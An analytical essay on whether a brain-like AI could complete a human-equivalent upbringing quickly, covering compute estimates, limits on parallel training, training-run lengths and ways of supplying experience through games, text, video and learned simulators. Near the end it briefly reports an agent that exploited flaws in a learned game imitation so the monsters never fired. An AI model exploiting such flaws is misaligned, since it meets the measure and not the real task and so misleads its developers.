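Someone who found the right algorithm could check P2 without simulating a whole upbringing. One year of brain activity at the central rate is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish in nine days. If the system then had the abilities of a one-year-old, that would be much better evidence for the lifetime anchor than any comparison with language models. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the algorithm, the inherited settings or the experience supplied could be at fault.

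### Two weeks of computing

To perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, hardware has to sustain about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 827 times the brain's central rate. That takes about 2,070 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. At the earlier price of $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $2.1 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed, so about 830 of them would be enough.

With Cotra's penalty, the computation, number of chips and cost are all 1,000 times larger. A two-week run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 2.1 million H100s, and costs about $2.1 billion. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The next table compares these cases with the others in this section. Its last column uses the average speed of the hardware that trained Grok 3, about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

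| Assumption | Computation (FLOP) | H100s needed for two weeks | Time on Grok 3's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2025 estimate | 2 × 10²² | about 40 | 7 minutes |
| Central brain rate, no penalty | 10²⁴ | about 2,070 | 6 hours |
| Brain rate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, no penalty | 10²⁶ | about 210,000 | 26 days |
| Central brain rate, 1,000-fold penalty | 10²⁷ | about 2.1 million | 8.5 months |
| Brain rate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, no penalty | 10³⁰ | about 2.1 billion | 700 years |
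| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | about 2 × 10²⁰ | 70 trillion years |

Even if P2 is wrong by a factor of 1,000, a short maturation time is still possible on one of the largest clusters, as with Greenblatt's inefficient first version. If the computation is 10²⁷ FLOP, several months is more realistic than two weeks. At 10³⁰ FLOP, no hardware likely to exist soon would finish within a human childhood.

These times hold only if the work divides freely among the chips, which it can't in a seven-minute run. They also leave out memory. Carlsmith warns that processing speed often isn't what limits brain models. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a very large one, couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes that its connections required, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Schons's estimate that one human-scale simulation would need 20,000 GPUs also suggests a limit other than processing speed,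 since even at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, they would supply 2,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

Estimates of the memory a brain-like mind would need also differ. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes one byte, the total of 100 terabytes would fill about 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that an adult stores only about 10 gigabytes of information. He later raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and computing, told him that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of its memory needs. Cannell's *Brain efficiency* describes such a machine, in which about 1,000 GPUs would run about 1,000 copies of a single brain-sized network if somebody found the algorithm.

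If Cannell is right about memory and Byrnes about computation, a mind would need many more chips than the 40 in the table, but its upbringing could be shorter. The 1,250 H100s that hold its connections would also do its computing, and at 40% of peak speed they would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about 11 hours. This assumes that one mind could use that many chips at once, which depends on P3.

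## How far training can be run in parallel

Byrnes's third premise, P3, is that many chips can share the work of training one mind. They can't share it perfectly, because some learning steps depend on the results of earlier ones and the chips lose time sending each other data.

### Steps and batches

At each update, or *step*, the chips take a *batch* of training examples and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error on each example. The average over the batch is the *gradient*, which gives the direction to adjust the parameters. Chips can work on all the examples in a batch at once, so developers use extra chips mostly to process bigger batches, hoping to need fewer steps.

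Examples differ, so a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the right direction, and it is only safe to move the parameters a short way. A larger batch averages out the noise and allows a longer move. Once the noise has almost gone, doubling the batch doubles the computation and hardly improves the step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. S is the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a given level of performance, and Sₘᵢₙ and Eₘᵢₙ are the smallest possible values of each:

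(S/Sₘᵢₙ − 1) × (E/Eₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

The *critical batch size*, C, is Eₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ. Since E equals the batch size B times S, the formula rearranges to:

S = Sₘᵢₙ × (1 + C/B)  and  E = Eₘᵢₙ × (1 + B/C)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Smaller batches use less computation but take longer, and larger ones do the opposite. McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise in the gradient predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. This size ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of moments of play in the video game Dota 2. It was larger for harder tasks and grew during training.

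*Power Lines* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted C = 22.91 × D^0.47 for language models in 2024, where C is the critical batch in *tokens* (words or parts of words) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. With a trillion tokens, the critical batch is about 10 million tokens, and training takes at least about 100,000 steps. The table assumes that each step takes one second and that the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch.

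| Batch size (tokens) | Chips | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 unit | 1.1 million | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days |
| 10 million (critical) | 10 units | 200,000 | 2 trillion | 2.3 days |
| 100 million | 100 units | 110,000 | 11 trillion | 1.3 days |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 100,000 | unlimited | 1.2 days |

The first tenfold increase in chips saves more than ten days, but the second saves one day and uses five and a half times the computation. These figures are illustrative, because Zhang's team measured a model with only 302 million parameters, and a trillion tokens is far beyond what most such experiments cover.

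*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss (the measure of error) grows with the amount of data but barely changes with the size of the model. By Zhang's formula, ten times as much data needs about 3.4 times as many steps. Developers can try to reduce the number of steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical batch size rises during training. A newer training method may also help. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested one on 10.4 billion tokens and found that batches of 2 million did almost no harm, although Zhang's formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million for that much data.

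It is unclear what this implies for a mind that learns as a person does. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post guessed that people read, hear and think about a billion words in a lifetime. Under Zhang's formula, a language model could process a billion tokens in as few as 2,600 steps, or about 43 minutes at one second per step. But no language model reaches adult level on a billion words, and the formula describes learners that need far more data than people do.

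Another comment on the post points out that the brain seems to learn quickly at a batch size of one, and that nobody knows how. Perhaps it learns so much from each experience because each one changes how it understands the next. In that case the minimum number of examples (Eₘᵢₙ) would be small, but the minimum number of steps (Sₘᵢₙ) might not be, and the critical batch would be small too. Extra chips could then speed up each step but couldn't reduce the number of steps by much. If a mind had to make one update for every subjective second, 20 years would take about 630 million updates, and finishing in two weeks would leave 1.9 milliseconds for each.

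### AlphaStar and the 140 days

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes derived the 140 days from AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days and used 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's lifetime figure is ten times as much computation, so he multiplied the days by ten. Thirty subjective years in 140 days is about 80 subjective seconds per real second.

The 14-day figure is for an early version of AlphaStar, whose "league" of agents DeepMind trained with 16 TPUs (Google's AI chips) per agent, according to a statement quoted by bit-tech. Epoch AI lists the published system at 44 days for 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 400 days, and the speed-up would fall from 80 times to 27.

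The league is a bigger problem for the comparison than the dates. The published AlphaStar consisted of twelve agents, each with its own parameters and 32 chips. Much of the parallelism therefore came from training twelve agents at once, which doesn't tell us whether one agent could have used all 384 chips. If each agent accounted for a twelfth of the computation, one agent would need about 13 years at that rate to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

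Language models are better evidence for Byrnes's estimate, because each training run usually produces a single network. GPT-3's training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP over 15 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP at that pace would take 48 days. Later runs were much faster. His estimate of 140 days is therefore reasonable, even cautious, for current kinds of network. He said it holds only if a brain-like algorithm runs in parallel at least as well as AlphaStar did.

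### Signals between chips

Byrnes also considered a comparison that pointed to decades of training. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, compared brains and supercomputers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. Many of those links lead to data held on another chip, so the score depends more on communication than on arithmetic. AI Impacts estimated the brain's score by multiplying its 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per synapse per second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014 scored 23 trillion. At that rate, 30 subjective years would take between 23 years and eight centuries.

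Byrnes replied that a brain isn't a random network, since most of its connections are short. He imagined dividing a simulated brain among 400 chips, so that each would hold a cube of tissue 13.5 millimetres across. Only two kinds of signal would then have to travel between chips:

- Signals on long-range fibres. With 160,000 kilometres of them, typically 5 centimetres long, there would be about 3 billion fibres carrying at most 6 billion signals a second.
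- Signals on short fibres that happen to cross a border between two cubes. The borders add up to about 0.22 square metres, and at 350 billion fibres per square metre they would carry 8 to 160 billion signals a second.

Byrnes's estimate of the traffic between chips is a few thousand times smaller than AI Impacts' estimate. He advised treating his numbers with great caution, because a count of fibres in real samples of cortex was 17 times higher than the figure he used. Even with the higher count, the traffic would be more than 100 times smaller than AI Impacts estimated. AI Impacts had expected local connections to make the task only slightly easier.

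NVIDIA has since announced a record of 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s, about 18 times the 2014 figure. Without Byrnes's correction, that machine could run a brain at between 0.6 and 23 times human speed, and a 20-year upbringing would take between ten months and three decades. With the correction, each chip would hold a cube only 5 millimetres across. The machine would have 20 times as many chips as his example but less than three times as much border between cubes. The network could support at least 950 times human speed with his fibre count, or between about 56 and 1,100 times with the higher count. Finishing the upbringing in two weeks would require about 520 times human speed, so this kind of simulation might be too slow even after the correction.

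Signals that stay on one chip also take time, because the chip has to fetch the strength of each connection from memory. At 520 times human speed, each of the 8,192 chips would handle between 1 and 41 trillion synaptic signals a second. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so at one byte per signal it could keep up with the low figure, but the high one would need about 12 times that speed. Byrnes expects an efficient version of the brain's algorithm to need less communication as well as less computation.

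Delay is a separate problem from data volume, and more bandwidth doesn't reduce it. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a synapse. At 520 times human speed, the equivalent delay is 1.9 microseconds. Light travels less than 400 metres through an optical fibre in that time, and network equipment adds further delay. If the algorithm needs its parts to stay in step as closely as neighbouring neurons do, the chips have to sit close together, probably in one building.

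This weakens the calculation behind P3, which starts from chips being ten million times faster than brains. That figure compares how fast the two can carry out basic operations. A message between chips takes perhaps 2 microseconds, while a busy neuron fires about every 10 milliseconds, so the chips' advantage in communication is only about 5,000. A speed-up of 520 uses about a tenth of that. The remaining margin of about 10 is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 that Byrnes allowed for clumsy engineering, though a single chip that could hold the whole mind would have more room.

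Even familiar training methods leave much of the hardware's capacity unused. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed during pre-training, partly because they wait for memory and for each other. At those rates, the two-week run in the previous section would need about 47 to 110 H100s instead of about 40.

### Ten copies of one mind

Running copies of a model in parallel is another way to use more hardware, if developers can merge what the copies learn. In the comments on his 2021 post, Byrnes imagined ten identical copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether everything the copies learned could then be combined into one model that is no worse than if it had done the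 ten things in turn.

He expected a machine-learning engineer to say that training can be run in parallel, since engineers have always trained networks that way, and a biologist to say that it can't, since brains didn't evolve to do it. His own view was in between. Some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, but he was cautiously optimistic that copies could be merged if their subjects are different enough and they merge and split again often. His 140-day estimate assumes the worst case, that the biologist is right.

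Another commenter objected to the biologist's answer, arguing that animals can't split and merge even if their learning algorithms would allow it, so the absence of this ability in nature is no evidence that it's impossible. He added that AlphaZero trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played in parallel, each at an ordinary pace. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful but was unsure whether it would cut 30 subjective years to 15, five, or two.

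Engineers' experience suggests that current networks can be trained in parallel, with some qualifications. In an ordinary training run, every chip or group of chips holds the same parameters, works on different examples and shares its results at each step, so the copies stay identical. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method is closer to what Byrnes asks about, because copies of a language model train separately for hundreds of steps before the method averages their changes. In a 2023 test, eight copies did about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way, even when each saw a different kind of text. Some of the largest runs now span several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models whose developers used more than one cluster.

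Current neural networks need far more data than a person does, so there is plenty to divide among copies trained in parallel. It is harder to know how well this would work for a learner that takes a lot from each hour of experience. If one copy reads a book about trucks while another builds a sandcastle, and the book would have changed what the sandcastle taught, the merged mind misses that lesson. The critical batch size also implies that, beyond a certain number of copies, each additional hour of experience mostly repeats what the others have contributed.

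If a fraction f of an upbringing has to happen in sequence and n copies share the rest, the time falls to f + (1 − f)/n of the original. With ten copies and a quarter of the upbringing in sequence, the speed-up is about three. Byrnes's hundredfold speed-up is too small by a factor of 5.2 to reach his figure of two weeks. Ten copies could make up the difference only if no more than about 10% of the upbringing had to happen in sequence, and unlimited copies only if no more than about 19% did. Nobody knows the true fraction, but 10% looks optimistic because children spend so much time on things that build on earlier things.

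### How long large runs take

Developers of the largest models have increased the number of chips they use much faster than the length of their training runs. The figures below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Published | Computation (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
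| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 days |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, training computation grew more than a thousandfold and training time sixfold, so computation per day grew nearly 200-fold. This is good evidence that the training of language models can be spread across more chips. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 used about a hundredth of Grok 3's computation but took the longest to train, presumably because their developers had fewer chips. The leading models from GPT-4 to Grok 3 took around 90 days.

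The newest runs seem to be longer. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An outside tracker, *GPT 6*, estimates that pre-training lasted about six months, from around January to around July 2026, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed those dates. If run length had grown 1.4 times a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would be about five months.

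Reinforcement learning adds a stage that is harder to run in parallel. A model produces each attempt one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 2.8 hours, however many other attempts run at the same time. Waiting for such attempts before each of 1,000 updates would take 116 days. Developers can shorten the wait by training on attempts that began under slightly older parameters. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, because the work consists largely of running the model.

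Pauses in training can also lengthen the time a mind takes to mature. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold. A two-week pause would double the maturation time of a mind that otherwise needed two weeks of training.

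### The longest run worth doing

Even if a learning method did need years, a developer might do better by waiting. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived a limit on run length from this idea. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, buys all the hardware at time S, and trains until the deadline. Hardware improves at a continuous rate g, so the computation per dollar is proportional to:

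e^(gS) × (T − S)

As the developer waits, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g, so the best run length depends only on the rate of improvement, not on the deadline. With the 2022 estimate for hardware, g = 0.281 a year, the best run length is about 3.6 years.

Better algorithms add to g, because a developer who starts later can also use them. Sevilla and colleagues used a rate of 0.541 a year, based on a measured 44-fold fall over seven years in the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition. Adding it gives 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or about 15 months.

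Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer figures. Its estimate of hardware progress hardly changed, at 1.35 times a year (a rate of 0.30), but its estimate of algorithmic progress rose to three times a year (a rate of 1.10). The limit fell to 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14, almost entirely because of the faster algorithmic progress. At these rates, a developer with a two-year deadline who waits 15 months and then trains for just under nine gets about 2.2 times as much effective computation as one who trains for the full two years. If run lengths keep growing at 1.4 times a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be years off in either direction.

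If budgets also grow quickly and the developer has to buy all its chips at the start, the advantage of waiting is even greater, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the longest worthwhile training run is 6.5 months. Their May 2026 revision gives 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run. A developer who rents chips has a reason to wait until close to the deadline and then rent a great many at once, to the extent that the learning can run in parallel.

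There is good evidence that developers don't choose run lengths by planning around future hardware. Across 95 past runs, the chips were on average two and a half years behind the newest, although up-to-date ones would have provided about twice the computation per dollar. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. New chips appear only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no better hardware, and a company that owns its chips can use them for other work after the run. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they don't plan around future hardware. Epoch accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expects a limit on run length of roughly a year. The longest run in the sample lasted six months, which is consistent with that limit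 but also with many others.

The argument that developers would choose to start later assumes that progress makes the learning faster. Newer chips and better algorithms might do little to shorten an upbringing that consists mostly of steps in a fixed order. A chip that offers more computation per dollar by doing more things at once doesn't speed up steps that must happen one after another. If nothing could shorten a 20-year upbringing, a developer would gain nothing by starting later.

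### The same ability in less time

Leading runs have become longer because developers keep aiming for more capable models, but the time needed to reach any fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that scored slightly higher across 22 tests in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is 55 times faster on a quarter as many chips, though the chips were much better.

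In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as they can on a fixed set of eight H100s. The first time, in 2024, was 45 minutes. Contestants had cut it to three minutes by January 2025 and to two minutes 20 seconds later that year, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. The record has since fallen below 90 seconds, according to *NanoGPT Speedrun*, a machine-written summary of the project's code by lzwjava, which would make the current method at least 30 times faster than the first on the same chips.

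These records seem to strengthen Byrnes's argument that developers will speed up their software before accepting a slow run. If the first adult mind took six months to form, the second design might take weeks. But contestants know from the start that the task is possible and what counts as success, and because each attempt takes minutes, they can try thousands of variations, which a developer whose runs last months can't do. Gundlach also warns in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the competition misses effects that appear only at larger scale, and that contestants tune their methods to this one benchmark.

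Another track of the competition measures serial steps directly. Contestants may change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the schedules and a few settings to reach the target loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents tried about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May 2026 and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later listed a result of 2,726 steps by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the best human result. By those figures, the starting point was about 3,290 steps and the human record about 2,600, a reduction of only a fifth.

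## Whether experience can be supplied faster than life supplies it

Byrnes's fourth premise, P4, is that developers can give an artificial mind the experience it needs much faster than life would. Adding chips shortens the mind's upbringing only if they have experience to process. If some essential part of growing up happens only at the speed of the outside world, a fast computer will sit idle for most of the upbringing.

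### The case for twenty years

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Ana, a former zookeeper, spends years raising Jax, a "digient", or digital creature that lives in a virtual world. When she tries to interest a robotics company in Jax and his friends, she finds that it wants a genius that is complete from the start. She concludes that nobody can build one, because common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, and "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Chiang gave much the same opinion in the notes to his 2019 collection *Exhalation*, where he wrote that producing a useful person takes at least twenty years of steady effort and that he saw no reason why teaching an artificial being should go faster.

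The argument has three premises:

- Common sense and good judgement come only from experience.
- Nobody can replace that experience with a shorter set of rules that has the same effect.
- Experience arrives only at the speed of life.

The first two premises are plausible. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began writing down common sense by hand in 1984 and collected millions of rules without producing a machine with an adult's judgement. But the phrase "algorithmically incompressible" supports only the second premise. In information theory, a string of digits is incompressible if no program shorter than the string can produce it. Nobody can shorten a list of a million random digits, yet a computer can read the list in a fraction of a second. So a mind might need all twenty years' worth of experience and still get through it in far less than twenty years.

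The claim that experience can be gained only at the pace of ordinary life is the weakest premise, and Chiang's story contains exceptions to it. New digients need a few subjective months to learn to see, move their limbs and understand solid objects, but their makers run them fast enough that this takes about a week. Digients can do their equivalent of sleeping at high speed, so trainers in America, England and Australia then teach them around the clock. A later kind of digient happily studies alone for weeks of subjective time, and does better on mathematics tests than the others after much less contact with people.

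Most digients can't grow up at high speed without people, though. Researchers put copies of literate digients on islands stocked with books and software, and run them fast. With nobody to encourage them, the digients stop doing lessons and gradually lose their skills. Ana's friend Derek concludes that a mind needs "cultivation by other minds". Ana tells the robotics company that a large enough society of digients could eventually manage without humans and run at high speed, though she is far from confident about it. The story fits the claim that some of a mind's experience has to come from people, who live at human speed. That claim is narrower than the third premise and easier to defend than Ana's, though a novella can't show that it is true.

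### Years of play in a few days

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes proposes using books, videos and virtual worlds, with a little real-world practice at the end. Developers have tested training in virtual worlds most thoroughly with games.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The table compares it with two systems that learned video games, and assumes that a chess game between people lasts an hour.

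| System | Experience | Calendar time | Speed-up over real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, or about 5,000 years | 9 hours | about 4.9 million times |
| AlphaStar, early version | up to 200 years for one agent | 14 days | about 5,200 times |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 296 days | about 55,000 times |

DeepMind's figure of 200 years is far smaller than the 10,000 lifetimes of play that Cotra attributed to AlphaStar, so estimates of experience depend heavily on what they include. But even the lower figure, which works out to 5,200 times real time, is ten times the speed-up needed to fit an upbringing into two weeks.

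Games allow this because a program can run exact copies of the game on thousands of processors at once. Every game ends with a clear result, so nobody has to judge the learner's performance, and losing does no harm. When a system plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, which keeps the games usefully difficult. The speeds in the table are totals across many copies playing at once (AlphaZero used 5,000 chips just to generate games), so no single copy played that fast.

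These systems also needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about one six-hundredth of AlphaZero's total. An exact simulator lets a developer make up for inefficient learning with a huge amount of practice. That is impossible where no simulator exists, because a system cannot get 45,000 years of practice with real patients or customers.

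However, the amount of practice needed can fall sharply. In 2015, a DeepMind system learned each of several dozen Atari games from about 38 days of play. In 2021, EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above a human tester's across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, about 460 times less. It learned a model of each game, used it to plan ahead, and went over the same two hours of play many times. *Sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, therefore affects experience time as much as simulator speed does.

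### A childhood of words

By age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Large language models train on trillions of words, and each trillion equals the combined total heard by 20,000 five-year-olds.

Fifty million words, spoken live at 150 words a minute, would take 231 days without a break. A computer can read them in minutes or hours, so language is no obstacle to P4 if recorded words are enough. Since 2023, researchers have tested this in the BabyLM Challenge, where entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category for English, Dutch and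 Chinese. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers have limited repeated reading to about ten passes since 2025 because no child hears the same material dozens or hundreds of times. One of the organisers' comparison models went through 100 million words ten times in 12,330 updates, which would take about three and a half hours at one update per second.

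The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model in the review by Bazin and colleagues scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the majority answer of a group scores 96%.

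Results from 2026 are no better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May the leading English score in the 100-million-word category was 80.75%, and the best Dutch and Chinese models scored 81.70% and 78.60% on similar tests after 50 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 10-million-word category, the models with the highest overall scores on 8 September got between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. The paper's own model was in first place. The 81% model came from an earlier edition with no limit on repeated reading, which probably explains some of the difference.

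Grammar is the easiest part for these models. Among the models Yang and colleagues compare, scores on everyday physical reasoning ranged from 36 to 41, where guessing gives 37.5. Scores for tracking objects moved between boxes ranged from 17 to 29, and guessing among the five answers in the 2025 version of that test would give 20. Models in this kind of study also do hardly better than chance at forming certain questions, however much text they read within the limit.

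A model may need much more text than a childhood contains before it can learn from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing models by putting a few examples of a task in the prompt, but found that models trained on so few words couldn't reliably learn that way. They cite earlier research that the internal mechanism for this appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If an adult mind is defined as one that can learn a job, this ability matters more than the grammar score.

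Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive, concluding from the first challenge that models can learn robust linguistic patterns from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child does. That is compatible with the weaker results above, because a model can get most of the grammar right and still miss the harder constructions.

Models gain less than a child from the same number of words, but a child also has an inherited brain structure, senses, and people who respond. BabyLM has tried to supply the last two. In its 2025 category for models trained on images as well as text, the only entry did worse than the organisers' comparison models, which did worse than most of those trained on text alone. In another category, a larger language model corrected or graded the student model's writing, and Charpentier and colleagues concluded that this wasn't yet as effective as ordinary training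 on text. That result counts slightly against Derek's view that minds need cultivation, but the teachers were language models, and some gave only scores. Most entrants are also small academic groups, and the organisers suspect that the image data they provided held the models back.

Although developers can give a model as many words in an afternoon as a child encounters growing up, nobody has a method that learns as much from them as a child does. For language, developers can compensate with the trillions of words people have already written, but they can't do that for kinds of experience nobody has recorded.

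### A childhood of sight

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 against measuring experience in words. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second, the child's brain has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The training text of a large language model at the time came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, one-fiftieth as much. LeCun concluded that systems trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence.

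Critics object that most of those bytes are repetitive, since neighbouring fibres carry similar signals and a room looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a learner needs some repetition, because it learns by predicting one part of what it sees from another. A stronger objection is that children blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of this data. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten. At ten bits a second, 16,000 hours comes to 72 megabytes, about 16 million times less than LeCun's figure. The amount that goes into learning is probably somewhere between his figure, which includes everything that arrives, and theirs, which includes only what a person uses in the moment.

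The disagreement matters little for P4, because even LeCun's figure is easy to deliver. Twenty years of sight at 16 waking hours a day would come to about 8.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Delivering that in two weeks would require 7 gigabytes a second, which six ten-gigabit connections could carry.

Another disadvantage of film is that it doesn't respond to the viewer. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, pulling the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The carried kittens failed tests such as putting out a paw before touching a surface, but passed after two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment suggests that watching isn't enough, and that a short period of practice can make up for a lot of passive experience, as Byrnes expects.

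### Physical skill and learned worlds

OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers by giving it about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. The researchers varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the skill would carry over to the real hand. A 2019 version learned to handle a Rubik's Cube over about 13,000 simulated years, with a conventional program choosing which face to turn next. It completed 60% of its attempts when the solution took 15 turns, but only 20% when the cube was as scrambled as possible. Walking is easier to learn, and in 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues taught it to thousands of simulated four-legged robots on one graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and the skill worked on a real robot.

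For many physical skills, such as cooking or nursing, there is no simulator as good as these. Developers are therefore training *world models*, networks that learn to predict what will happen next, including the results of an action. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) comes close to Byrnes's recipe. It learned first from more than a million hours (114 years) of video, and then from 62 hours (less than three days) of recordings of robot arms at work. Arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data could then pick up objects and put them down where the researchers wanted, but a toddler can do this too.

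A mind can also practise inside a learned world. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), describes DreamerV3, an agent that improves by predicting the results of its actions. It was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task with many steps, without examples of human play. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced the same year, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. Genie 3 runs at ordinary viewing speed, 24 frames a second, and its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes. A developer could run many such worlds at once, but a mind in any one of them would gain experience no faster than a person does. DreamerV3 avoids this limit by predicting compact summaries instead of full pictures.

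Learned worlds also contain mistakes, and a learner can come to rely on them. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a network's imitation of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, which was useless in the real game. The researchers reduced the problem by making the imitation less predictable. A larger difficulty is that a world model learns from recordings, so it is least reliable about situations nobody has recorded, and the learner would still have to experience those at the speed of the real world.

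### People and slow results

A mind could learn much about judging whom to trust from books, films and records of how people have behaved. Simulated people might help too. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model play each of them. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. That is impressive for surveys, but it doesn't show that a model can imitate a business partner who is honest for five years and then becomes dishonest.

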